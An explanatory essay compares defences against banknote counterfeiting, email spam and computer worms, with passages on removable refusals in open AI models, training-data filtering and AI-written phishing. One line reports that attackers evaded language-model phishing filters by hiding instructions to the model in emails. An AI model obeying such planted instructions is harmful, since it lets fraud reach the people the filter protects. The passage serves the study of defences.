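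The code first appeared in Photoshop CS in October 2003. If a user tries to open a detailed picture of a banknote, the program recognises the note and refuses. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* says the company added the code at the central banks' request. Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, also found the code in the rival editor Paint Shop Pro, in Hewlett-Packard's printer software and in Canon's scanner software. The code could therefore block a counterfeiter's attempt to scan, edit or print a note.

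CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures* reports that some customers complained of censorship and feared that Adobe would later block copyrighted or adult images. The president of a Photoshop users' group argued that the government should deal with counterfeiting itself and keep its powers out of commercial software. Adobe denied that it was moving towards wider control and said the check slowed the program by only a fraction of a second.

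Unlike the US export restrictions on encryption, the scheme was voluntary. Murdoch reports that Adobe and the maker of Paint Shop Pro said that including the code was optional and that they never saw its source code. The free editor GIMP did not include it. GIMP is open source, so anyone can read and change its code. A detection method would have been hard to keep secret there, and users could have removed it. People could avoid Photoshop's check by using GIMP or an older copy of Photoshop, although a scanner or printer with its own check might still stop them.

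The National Research Council concluded that such restrictions "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but do not stop a determined hacker. Since most new counterfeiters were casual, the restrictions could still have been useful.

### Canada's redesigned notes

The other response was to make the notes harder to copy and easier to check. The Bank of Canada had already done this in 1989 by giving its $50 note a foil patch that turned from gold to green when tilted. Copiers and scanners could not reproduce the effect, and the patch protected the higher denominations for most of the 1990s.

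The Bank then tried to save money, because the government was cutting costs and debit cards seemed likely to replace much of the cash in use. It also planned to print on a new material, a layer of plastic between two sheets of paper, but the supplier withdrew in December 1999. The new $10 note of January 2001 and the $5 note a year later therefore used cotton paper with weaker protections, including three iridescent maple leaves in place of the planned watermark. Counterfeiters copied the $10 heavily, and at the 2004 peak there were 1,292 fake $10 notes for every million genuine ones. The rate for $20 notes, most of which were still of an older design, reached 601.

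In 2002 the Bank adopted a broader strategy, which Moxley and colleagues set out in four parts:

- **Better notes.** New $20, $50 and $100 notes appeared in 2004 with a holographic stripe, a watermark, a colour-changing thread, and a number that is complete only against the light. The Bank gave the $10 the same features in 2005 and the $5 in 2006.
- **Training.** Bank staff taught shop workers, banks and police what to check. The Bank unveiled each new high-value note weeks or months before issuing it, so that shops and makers of cash machines could prepare.
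- **Enforcement.** The Bank pressed police and prosecutors to treat counterfeiting as a serious crime.
- **Withdrawal.** Banks removed older notes from circulation faster, because a well-protected new note does little good while shops still accept the old one.

A further redesign switched the notes to polymer, a plastic that can carry transparent windows. The Bank of Canada's *Canada’s New Polymer Bank Notes* (2011) scheduled the release of the $100 note for November 2011, the $50 for March 2012 and the rest by the end of 2013.

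The table shows the number of fakes found in circulation per million genuine notes of all denominations. The 2004 rate comes from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the next two from the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*, and the 2009 rate from a Bank of Canada summary covering 2009 to 2018. Later figures come from the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025) and the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* (2026), and from dividing the Bank's count of fakes by its count of genuine notes.

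| Year | Fakes passed | Per million genuine notes | Stage of the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 552,700 | 470 | Striped $20, $50 and $100 |
| 2005 | 402,568 | 326 | Upgraded $10 |
| 2006 | 287,088 | 221 | Upgraded $5 |
| 2009 | 66,687 | 45 | Striped notes, before polymer |
| 2014 | 62,418 | 36 | All denominations available in polymer |
| 2016 | 17,494 | 9 | Few paper notes left in use |
| 2018 | 33,405 | 16 | New vertical $10 in November |
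| 2024 | 22,478 | 9 | No new design |
| 2025 (provisional) | 42,175 | about 17 | No new design |

The 2025 rate is an estimate that assumes about as many genuine notes as in 2024. As Reid points out in *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting*, these rates all count every genuine note, including those that people never spend. If people hoard more cash, the rate falls even if shops receive just as many fakes. Hoarding cannot explain the Canadian improvement, though, because the number of fakes itself fell by 88% between 2004 and 2009.

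Each redesign gave the Bank only a temporary advantage. By 2008 counterfeiters had learned to copy the striped $100 note and passed more than 63,700 fakes, mainly in Toronto and Montreal. Polymer designs made up 37% of fakes in 2016 and 84% in 2019. In February 2026 police in Nanaimo, British Columbia, described a batch of fakes on similar plastic, all with the same serial number and a holographic sticker that peeled off (Nanaimo RCMP, *RCMP warn of counterfeit $50 and $100 bills circulating in community*, 2026). The Bank of Canada plans to issue a new $20 with stronger protections in early 2027, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

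The response was also expensive. The Bank's yearly spending on currency rose from 66 million Canadian dollars in 2001 to 123 million in 2006, when it was paying for new notes as well as training. The fakes passed in the peak year had a face value of 12.9 million dollars, but that figure doesn't include the cost of shops refusing genuine money, which the Bank most wanted to prevent. Banks, shops and operators of vending and gambling machines also spent an estimated 100 million dollars adjusting machines to the polymer notes. A polymer note costs more than twice as much to make as the paper note it replaced, but lasts about four times as long.

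### How much each response contributed

Photoshop gained its detection code in October 2003, the striped notes followed in 2004, and counterfeiting then fell. The dates alone don't show how much each change contributed, and police and courts were also changing their practices at the time. In its 2006 report, the Bank attributed the decline mainly to the new notes and to police breaking up counterfeiting operations, and also mentioned tougher courts and better checks by shops. It did not list detection software among the causes.

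Comparing different notes that circulated at the same time gives better evidence, because they faced the same police, cashiers and software. Moxley and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the fakes found between 2004 and 2006 imitated older series, although the Bank was already withdrawing those notes. The 1980s series carried hidden codes that copiers and scanners could recognise, so the codes do not explain why counterfeiters preferred it to the striped notes. The difference was even clearer with polymer notes, which had a counterfeiting rate of only 0.56 per million when they made up 75% of notes in circulation, according to Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes*.

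These comparisons make redesign look more effective than it was overall, because some counterfeiters switched to the weaker notes. A Bank of Canada analyst quoted in *Instances of counterfeiting triple in 2013, but few get solved* said that polymer had pushed counterfeiters towards old paper notes. Looking only at the low rates since 2016 also overstates polymer's effect, because Canada's rate had already fallen by about 90% by 2009, two years before its first polymer note. Euro notes, which are cotton paper, had a rate of 14 per million in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Counterfeit euro cases drop to record low, but vigilance urged by ECB*. The rate for Australia's polymer $50 has varied between 3.9 and 60.6 per million since 2003, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Detected Australian counterfeits by denomination*.

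There is much less evidence about the detection code, since nobody counted the people who gave up when a program would not open their scan. The code did not end desktop counterfeiting. In 2014, more than ten years after it appeared in Photoshop, inkjet and toner printing still accounted for over 99% of the Canadian fakes that people passed or police seized. By 2025, 60% came from offset presses, which are professional equipment. This could mean that better notes had stopped many amateurs, but police seized 143,004 fake notes that year, and a few large seizures can change the percentages.

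A calculation in the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) gives one reason why changing the note may work better than restricting the printer. It compares two hypothetical security features. The first prevents 10% of counterfeit production and makes 90% of attempts to spend a fake fail. The second prevents 90% of production and stops 10% of attempts to spend a fake. In the council's model, the first leaves about a third as much fake money in circulation as the second, because a fake faces a new check each time someone tries to spend it, while a barrier to production works only once.

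The council offered this as an illustration, and nobody had measured several of the rates it needs, including the share of attempts to spend a fake that succeed. The advantage would also be smaller for amateur notes, which the council says rarely pass through more than one transaction. Still, both the comparisons between notes and the model favour redesign and checking over the software restriction. The redesign also depended on one institution issuing every Canadian banknote and on nearly all of them eventually passing through a bank's machines, and few other harms have a chokepoint like this.

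### Refusals and missing capabilities in AI models

An AI model trained to refuse harmful requests resembles Photoshop with its code for detecting banknotes. A counterfeiter blocked by this code had to find another program, but the user of an open model can remove the refusals and keep the model's full capability.

Some limits on home counterfeiting were harder to remove because they came from the equipment itself. An ordinary inkjet printer cannot print a colour-changing foil patch, whatever software controls it. AI developers can try to create a similar limit by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that the model never learns some of what an attacker would want.

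Moonshot, a Beijing company, did this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to concern that increasingly autonomous AI could speed up hacking.

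That reduction roughly doubled the share of the test that the model failed. But Moonshot's previous model had scored only 33%, so removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next. The effect was probably limited because hacking relies heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep, since it was selling the model as a rival to the best American ones for writing code. Blocking banknote copying does not have this problem, because hardly any honest user of a home printer needs to reproduce a security foil.

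Leaving material out of the training data has one advantage over a refusal, which is that the model never learns the complete skill. Someone who wants the missing knowledge has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which usually takes more work than undoing a refusal. This is still possible, just as the Nanaimo counterfeiters could add a holographic sticker that their printer could not produce. The test score also does not measure how many attacks the change will prevent, just as the number of copies of Photoshop with detection code did not measure how many people stopped printing money.

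## Email spam: filters, sender checks and the spammers' income

Anyone can run a mail server, and the original protocol lets senders put any name and address on a message. This made spam (unsolicited bulk messages) cheap to send. No single institution controls email the way a central bank controls its banknotes, so none could redesign it when spam became a nuisance. Most of the defences came from the organisations that receive mail.

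### The growth and decline of spam

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation, emailed an advertisement for the company's new computers to about 400 users of Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet. The network's managers complained, and few people followed his example while the network remained small and non-commercial. In April 1994 two Arizona immigration lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the US green card lottery on more than 5,000 discussion groups on Usenet, a system of public message boards. They said the advertisement brought in $100,000 of business, and others soon tried the same thing by email.

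By January 2004 more than half of all email was spam. That month Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told the World Economic Forum that "two years from now, spam will be solved". He wanted to deter spammers by making unknown senders answer a puzzle that only a person could solve, let their computer work on a calculation for several seconds, or risk a small payment that the recipient could claim. Email providers never adopted any of these ideas on a large scale. The computer scientists Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton worked out, also in 2004, that a calculation long enough to stop spammers, who could use other people's infected machines, would also stop many honest senders.

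Spam kept growing until it peaked around 2009, and it made up 80% to 90% of all email in the years before 2012, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). Kaspersky, a security company that measures spam through its own products, put the share at about 85% in 2009 and 44.99% in 2025. Its yearly figure has stayed between roughly 45% and 49% since 2021, so the decline has largely stopped.

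These percentages count messages before filtering. People with accounts at large providers now see little of the spam sent to them, so Gates was less wrong than the percentages suggest. Spam's share of email can also fall because legitimate mail grows or because spammers move to social networks and text messages.

### Blocklists and word filters

The oldest common defence is the blocklist. When a machine connects to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up the machine's internet address in a shared list of known spam sources and refuses the mail if it finds a match. This works while spam keeps coming from the same addresses, so spammers responded by sending through botnets, networks of infected computers controlled by a remote operator.

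In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) observed this contest from inside the Storm botnet. They checked its machines against one blocklist, which held 4 to 6 million addresses at a time. Of the 40,864 infected machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and the others typically followed within an hour and a half. But the list only protected organisations that consulted it, and many small mail domains seemed to have no effective defence. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) found that the operators of another botnet, Rustock, filled their messages with millions of meaningless web domains to clog lists of spam-advertised sites.

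Other filters look at the words. Microsoft and Stanford researchers described a Bayesian spam filter in 1998, and the programmer Paul Graham popularised the method in a 2002 essay, *A Plan for Spam*. The filter counts how often each word occurs in past spam and in past legitimate mail, then applies Bayes' rule:

P(spam | word) = P(word | spam) × P(spam) / (P(word | spam) × P(spam) + P(word | legitimate) × P(legitimate))

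Suppose that half of someone's incoming mail is spam, and that "replica" occurs in 5% of the spam and 0.1% of the legitimate mail. A message containing the word is then spam with probability

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.5) = 0.98

A real filter combines many words, most simply by treating them as independent and multiplying their ratios. "Replica" is 50 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. If the message also mentions a colleague's surname, which is 20 times as common in legitimate mail, the odds of spam drop to 50/20, or 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. A filter that blocks anything above 95% would stop the message without the surname and deliver the one with it.

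Graham published the method, and anyone could download free filters such as SpamAssassin, so spammers could test their messages before sending them. This openness did defenders little harm, because the word counts came from each recipient's own mail, which a spammer could not see. A spammer writing to a million strangers in 2002 had no practical way to find out which surname would help a message get past each one's filter.

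Spammers responded to content filters by varying their wording. The Storm botnet gave its machines templates and lists of interchangeable phrases, which they used to build a different message for every recipient. Kanich and colleagues say that filters also forced spammers to send more messages, and cite an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day.

### Checking who sent a message

Three standards let a receiving server check a sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiver verifies with a key the owner has published. Neither standard requires the domain it checks to match the one the reader sees in the "From" line. DMARC, a later standard, adds that requirement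 and lets the owner ask receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

A pass identifies the domain responsible for a message but does not show that the sender is honest. A criminal can register a domain that looks like a bank's and send mail that passes the checks, or break into a real customer's account. The checks still help, because a filter can judge mail by its domain's past behaviour only if other people cannot forge that domain. Telephone companies later adopted a similar check for caller numbers.

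For years many organisations did not set up the standards, because the benefit went mostly to the people receiving their mail. The large providers changed this by making delivery depend on authentication. In 2022 Gmail began to require some form of it, and Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that unauthenticated messages to its users fell by 75%. From February 2024 Google and Yahoo set stricter rules for bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing messages and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%.

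Google counted 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% reduction, and the number of bulk senders following recommended practice rose by half, according to *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells authentication services. Senders changed their behaviour greatly, but these figures don't measure spam, since a spammer who sets up authentication drops out of the count of unauthenticated messages. Kaspersky estimated that spam made up about 46% of email in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, so the rules had no obvious effect on how much spam people sent.

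The rules were also lenient at first. Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", with which a sender requests no action against mail that fails the check. Google began increasing temporary and permanent rejections of non-compliant mail only in November 2025, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

### Disconnecting the botnets

On 11 November 2008 two internet companies disconnected McColo, a hosting firm in California, after the journalist Brian Krebs showed them evidence about its customers. McColo had hosted the servers that controlled several of the largest botnets. The infected computers were still running but no longer received instructions, and worldwide spam fell by between half and three-quarters almost overnight. Spam returned to near its old level about four months later, after the operators had found other hosts and built new botnets.

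### What spammers earned

To find out how many people bought anything, Kanich and colleagues let the Storm botnet infect eight computers they controlled. Storm used these computers as relays between its operators and the machines that sent the spam. The researchers replaced the web links in the relayed instructions so that anyone who clicked would reach a harmless copy of the spammers' pharmacy site. The copy took no payment details, and the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale.

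Over 26 days, Storm's machines tried to send almost 350 million of these pharmacy messages. They produced 28 sales worth $2,732 in total, or about one sale for every 12 million messages. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign might have brought in $7,000 a day. They warned strongly against applying these rates to other campaigns. In two further campaigns, which tried to spread Storm itself, about 120 million messages led 541 people to run a program that the real spammers would have used to infect their computers.

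The pharmacy figures come to $7.86 in sales per million messages. The sender probably kept about half of that, or $3.93, and the rest went to the business that supplied the pills and the website. Commercial spam services charged about $80 per million messages, so a customer would have needed about $160 in sales per million to break even, some 20 times what Storm's messages brought in. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves, using machines they already controlled.

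Suppose better filters halve the number of messages that reach an inbox and nothing else changes. The spammer needs the same income per million messages sent to break even, but now has to earn twice as much per delivered message. The table applies this to Storm's income, using $1 and $3 as invented costs for a botnet's owner to send a million messages.

| Per million messages sent | Original delivery | Half as many delivered |
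|---|---|---|
| Sender's income | $3.93 | $1.97 |
| Profit if sending costs $1 | $2.93 | $0.97 |
| Profit if sending costs $3 | $0.93 | −$1.03 |
| Profit at the commercial price of $80 | −$76.07 | −$78.03 |

The sender with costs of $3 goes out of business, and the one with costs of $1 can carry on but has to send three times as many messages to make the same profit. Filters can therefore increase the total amount of spam while reducing how much people see and how much spammers earn.

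In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, not counting harm in other countries. They add that the cost would have been much higher without private investment in anti-spam technology.

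### The banks that processed the payments

One order in *Click Trajectories* shows how many businesses a sale involved. A botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link used a domain registered in Russia, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the bank was in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of this chain hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, identified the businesses behind sites selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders. Spammers had plenty of alternatives for most services. A new domain could cost less than a dollar, and there were thousands of hosting companies. But only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases the researchers could trace, and three of them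 served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam.

Few banks would knowingly accept merchants who sold through spam, and opening a new merchant account took days or weeks. Banks also held back part of a seller's revenue to cover refunds, and the seller could lose that money if the account closed. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse these sellers' transactions. With a modest number of test purchases, investigators could update the list of the sellers' banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

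Card companies and brand owners soon tried something similar. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, tightened the requirements for banks that served them and raised its fines. Brand owners made test purchases and reported the merchant accounts to the card networks, which pressed the banks to act. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years. Persistent complaints severely reduced credit-card sales of counterfeit software. Pharmacies suffered less because brand owners pursued them less carefully, but some programmes closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

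These businesses could not easily absorb such losses. Savage (2013), who worked on all three studies, put one such programme's profit at 16.3% of revenue, with a tenth of its advertisers bringing in about 80% of sales. Payment pressure probably contributed to the fall in spam after 2010. But SpamIt, a large pharmacy programme, closed in autumn 2010 and Microsoft took down Rustock in March 2011, so it is unclear from the dates how much each contributed.

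The banks were a chokepoint only for spam that sold things by credit card, not for phishing, in which the sender poses as someone trustworthy to obtain a password or a bank transfer.

### The CAN-SPAM Act

The main American law against spam, the CAN-SPAM Act, took effect in January 2004. It requires commercial emails to have accurate sender information, an honest subject line, a postal address and a way to opt out. It does not require the recipient's consent before the first message, and it overrode a California law that would have. Congress also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider a "do not email" register, but the agency advised against it because spammers could use it as a list of working addresses.

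Spam's share of email rose for about five years after the law took effect. Legitimate companies had reason to comply, but most spam came from others, and a seller whose business ran through six countries had little to fear from an opt-out rule. The law has been more useful against senders the authorities can identify. Robert Soloway, a prolific spammer in Seattle, was sentenced in 2008 to nearly four years in prison for fraud, spamming and a tax offence. In 2024 the camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million over marketing emails, which the FTC called its largest penalty under the Act.

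### What the defences cost

Every spam filter discards some legitimate email. In the winter of 2004–05, the American internet provider Verizon blocked much of the legitimate email sent to its customers from Europe, and it later settled a lawsuit over the blocking. Individual lost messages are harder to count, because the sender often gets no warning and the recipient does not know the message existed.

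Filtering also favours large providers. A company with hundreds of millions of accounts sees a new spam campaign almost at once and can learn from the messages its users report. Someone who runs a small server lacks this data and has to persuade the large companies to accept its mail. In 2022 the software engineer Carlos Fenollosa gave up a personal mail server after 23 years because the big providers kept rejecting or hiding its messages. Google and Yahoo could change the behaviour of bulk senders in 2024 only because so few senders could do without access to the two companies' users. Email is still open in that anyone may send a message, but a few companies now decide most of what people receive.

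### Spam and phishing written by AI

By April 2025, AI had written 51% of the spam in a sample that researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago analysed with the security company Barracuda. The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. The researchers trained their detector on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which they could assume people had written. The sample contained only emails that Barracuda's filters had caught, so it excludes those that got through. Spammers seemed to be using AI mainly to improve their English and test different wordings, not to invent new kinds of attack.

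In late 2024 Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported a controlled trial of phishing emails with 101 volunteers. AI tools searched the web for information about each person and wrote a personalized phishing email. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and 12% for an ordinary phishing email. The AI emails took far less human work than the experts' emails. However, the groups were small, and clicking a link doesn't necessarily lead to a stolen password.

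Generic messages did much worse. In 2025 Heiding and Reuters sent emails written by popular chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The two trials used different people and messages, so the gap is not an exact measure of the value of personalisation. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, reported in March 2025 that its AI system was 24% more effective than its human experts at fooling customers' employees, after being 31% less effective in 2023.

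Training people to resist phishing has had disappointing results. In a trial with more than 19,000 employees of UC San Diego's health system, those who received training failed simulated phishing tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who did not.

Language models can also serve as filters. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models, with these results for English:

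| Model | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail wrongly flagged | Flagged mail that was phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 10.0% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.9% | 2.4% | 66.7% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 24.1% | 18.0% |

Judging by the percentages, the test contained only nine phishing messages among 179, so the catch rates are rough. The false-alarm rates are more informative, and even the best of these models would wrongly flag about 24 of every 1,000 legitimate messages, which is too many for a filter that deletes mail without asking. All three models flagged more legitimate mail in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi than in English. Attackers who reworded their messages, hid instructions to the model in the text or switched languages succeeded in 10% to 40% of cases. A large provider would combine such a model with what it knows about the sender, so these results do not show how well a complete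 system works.

### Whether spammers still need bulk

The older defences relied on spam being sent in bulk. A large campaign gives a filter many similar messages to learn from, sends mail from the same machines to thousands of servers, and produces complaints. Spammers also needed bulk to make money, because almost nobody bought anything. AI can now supply personal details for every recipient at little cost, such as a colleague's surname, which a spammer in 2002 could not look up.

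Suppose, as a rough estimate, that researching and writing a personal message costs one cent, or $10,000 per million, and that a successful fraud brings in $500. The sender breaks even with one success in 50,000 messages, whereas Storm needed 12 million messages for a sale worth less than $100. Someone sending 4,000 a day, below Google's threshold for bulk senders, would need one victim about every 12 days to break even.

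Halving delivery would still hurt this sender, who would then need one victim among every 25,000 people reached. It would matter far less to criminals who take larger sums from each victim. Americans reported 21,442 cases of business email compromise to the FBI in 2024, with losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per case. With that average, a criminal could spend a dollar on each message, fail more than 100,000 times for each success and still make money. No realistic improvement in filtering would make such fraud unprofitable.

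But personal wording doesn't hide where a message came from. Storm already sent every recipient a different text, and most of its machines still ended up on a blocklist, because the list was based on the sending machine rather than the wording. An attacker today needs domains, servers or accounts, and new ones arouse suspicion. These defences are weakest against established accounts that criminals have taken over, because those accounts pass every authentication check and have a good history.

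The figures up to the end of 2025 do not show a surge. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report*, from an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counted 3.8 million attacks in 2025 and 3.76 million in 2024. It also warns that email systems now stop some users from forwarding phishing messages to the group, so its counts may miss a growing share. Kaspersky reported 15% more malicious email attacks in 2025. Reported losses from business email compromise fell slightly in 2024, from $2.95 billion in 2023. A shift from many crude messages to fewer convincing ones would not show up in these figures until losses began to rise.

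No company can cut off a spammer's access to an open model running at home. This matters less for ordinary spam, because the defences that worked targeted delivery and payment, and can still do so without controlling the software that writes or sends the messages. When a convincing request to change bank details comes from a supplier's real account, the remaining defence is usually for an employee to phone the supplier on a known number before making the change. Each company has to introduce that rule itself.

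## Computer viruses and worms: from floppy disks to automatic updates

Some of the computers in the spammers' botnets were infected with a virus, which attaches itself to programs or disks and spreads when people run or share them. Others were infected with a worm, which can spread without such help. Anybody with enough programming skill could write either. Unlike newspapers and mail providers, defenders could remove the flaw that let a worm in, but for about fifteen years most computer owners removed it too late.

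### From months to minutes

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote an experimental virus in about eight hours. He hid it in a program that drew diagrams of a user's files and advertised the program to other users of the same computer. In each of five trials the virus gave him full control of the machine within an hour, and in one it took less than five minutes. The administrators responded by banning further experiments.

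The ban made no difference to people elsewhere. In January 1986 two brothers who ran a computer shop in Lahore, Pakistan, wrote Brain, the first virus to spread widely on IBM PCs. It hid in the part of a floppy disk that a computer reads first, along with the brothers' names, address and telephone number. Brain could spread only when somebody carried a disk to another machine. The University of Delaware found it in October 1987, 21 months after it was written.

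Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. It entered Unix computers through flaws in two common programs and by guessing passwords. By morning it had reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers on the internet, according to a rough but often repeated estimate. The worm deleted nothing, but copies piled up on each machine until it was too slow to use. Programmers at Berkeley worked out countermeasures within about twelve hours, but many sites could not receive them because they had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. Within weeks the US defence research agency DARPA funded a coordination centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of attacks and circulate warnings and fixes.

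In early 1992, public fear of the Michelangelo virus far exceeded the damage it went on to do. The virus was set to overwrite part of an infected computer's hard disk on 6 March, Michelangelo's birthday. Newspapers quoted John McAfee, who sold antivirus software, as saying it might have infected five million machines. Only 10,000 to 20,000 were reported damaged. The publicity led many people to check their computers beforehand, which must have saved some of them, but the estimate of five million was probably far too high to begin with.

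The first popular virus-making kits appeared the same year. The Virus Creation Laboratory let people who could not program make a virus by picking its features from menus. Kits added thousands of entries to antivirus companies' lists but caused few outbreaks. Viruses from the same kit shared code that a scanner could recognise, and most of them never spread beyond collectors. An exception came in February 2001, when Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old in the Netherlands who claimed to have no programming skill, used a kit to make a worm that spread by email, posing as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. It clogged mail servers around the world within a day.

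De Wit was copying two earlier successes. Melissa, released in March 1999, was a Word document that emailed itself to the first 50 people in the victim's address book. ILOVEYOU, released from Manila in May 2000, posed as a love letter, sent itself to everyone in the address book and overwrote files. Philippine prosecutors had to drop the case against its author, Onel de Guzman, because the country had no law against what he had done.

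Code Red and Slammer spread without anyone having to open anything. Each infected machine tried random internet addresses to find other machines with the same flaw.

| Outbreak | How it spread | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, 1986 | Floppy disks | From Pakistan to a US university in 21 months |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Flaws in Unix programs, guessed passwords | Perhaps 6,000 computers overnight |
| Melissa, 1999 | Email attachments | More than 100,000 computers in three days |
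| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Email attachments | An estimated 45 million computers within days |
| Code Red, July 2001 | A flaw in Microsoft's web server | 359,000 computers in under 14 hours |
| Slammer, January 2003 | A flaw in Microsoft's database software | At least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes |

Slammer contained no destructive instructions, but its traffic disabled about 13,000 Bank of America cash machines and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. Microsoft had published patches for the flaws that Slammer and Code Red exploited, six months before Slammer spread and a month before Code Red did. The owners of the infected machines had not installed the patches, and CERT could warn them but not install the patches for them.

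### The epidemic threshold

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, researchers at IBM, explained in a 1991 paper why some viruses spread and most die out. They borrowed a model from the study of infectious disease. Let i be the share of computers infected, β the number of other computers that one infected machine would infect per month if all the others were clean, and δ the rate at which owners clean infected machines. A cleaned machine can catch the virus again. The infected share then changes at the rate

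di/dt = βi(1 − i) − δi

The first term counts new infections, and it includes the factor (1 − i) because contact with an already infected machine adds none. The second term counts cures. When few machines are infected, (1 − i) is close to 1, so the outbreak grows if β is greater than δ and shrinks if β is smaller. The epidemic threshold is therefore β = δ, and above it the infected share levels off at 1 − δ/β.

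Suppose an infected PC passes a virus to another machine every two months on average (β = 0.5), and its owner takes four months to notice and remove the virus (δ = 0.25). At these rates the virus spreads. The table shows two ways to stop it.

| | β per month | δ per month | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 | 0.25 | Infections at first double every 2.8 months and level off at half of all machines |
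| Faster cleaning, after five weeks on average | 0.5 | 0.8 | Infections halve about every 2.3 months |
| Fewer contacts, with 60% less disk-swapping | 0.2 | 0.25 | Infections halve about every 14 months |

Neither change protects every computer or cleans any of them instantly. Luck matters too, because a virus that starts on one machine may disappear before anyone shares a disk. In the first row of the table, this happens half the time. Kephart and White also found that viruses spread more slowly when people swap disks mostly within a small group, because many of the computers those disks reach are already infected. In later work with data from large businesses, they found only about one incident per 1,000 PCs per quarter, far below what the Michelangelo coverage suggested.

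### Why imperfect detection was enough

Cohen had proved in the 1980s that no program can detect every virus without making mistakes. Suppose a detector, D, could classify any program correctly. A programmer could then write a program, P, that runs D on its own code and does the opposite of what the result predicts. If D classifies P as a virus, P stops without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. If D classifies P as harmless, P infects other programs. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

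Defenders did not need the perfect scanner that the proof rules out, because an outbreak ends once the virus's spread falls below the threshold. In the example, a scanner that blocks 60% of attempted infections ends the outbreak by reducing β from 0.5 to 0.2, as a 60% cut in disk-swapping does. Any scanner that blocks more than half would be enough, provided that the virus does not change to avoid it.

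Early antivirus programs searched files for fragments of code from known viruses. Somebody had to catch a new virus before the antivirus company could analyse it and send its customers an update, usually on a disk. There was time for this when a virus took months to double its reach, but the Slammer worm's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, owners would have had to clean each machine within about 12 seconds, on average, to keep the worm below the threshold.

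The only useful defences against Slammer were those already in place. If owners had patched nine in ten of the vulnerable servers beforehand, each random probe would have been a tenth as likely to find a vulnerable one. The worm would have doubled every 85 seconds and infected about 7,500 machines. People would still have been too slow to stop it, but far fewer machines would have been flooding the network.

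### How Microsoft changed Windows

In January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all Microsoft employees that security should come before new features. The company then stopped developing Windows for about two months while some 8,500 staff took security training and searched existing code for flaws, at an estimated cost of $100 million.

The effort did not prevent the next outbreaks. In August 2003 the Blaster worm used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched 26 days earlier, and the company later counted at least eight million infected computers. Most home users did not know the patch existed. Businesses often knew but wanted to test it first in case it broke something. From October 2003 Microsoft released most patches on the second Tuesday of each month, which let companies schedule the testing.

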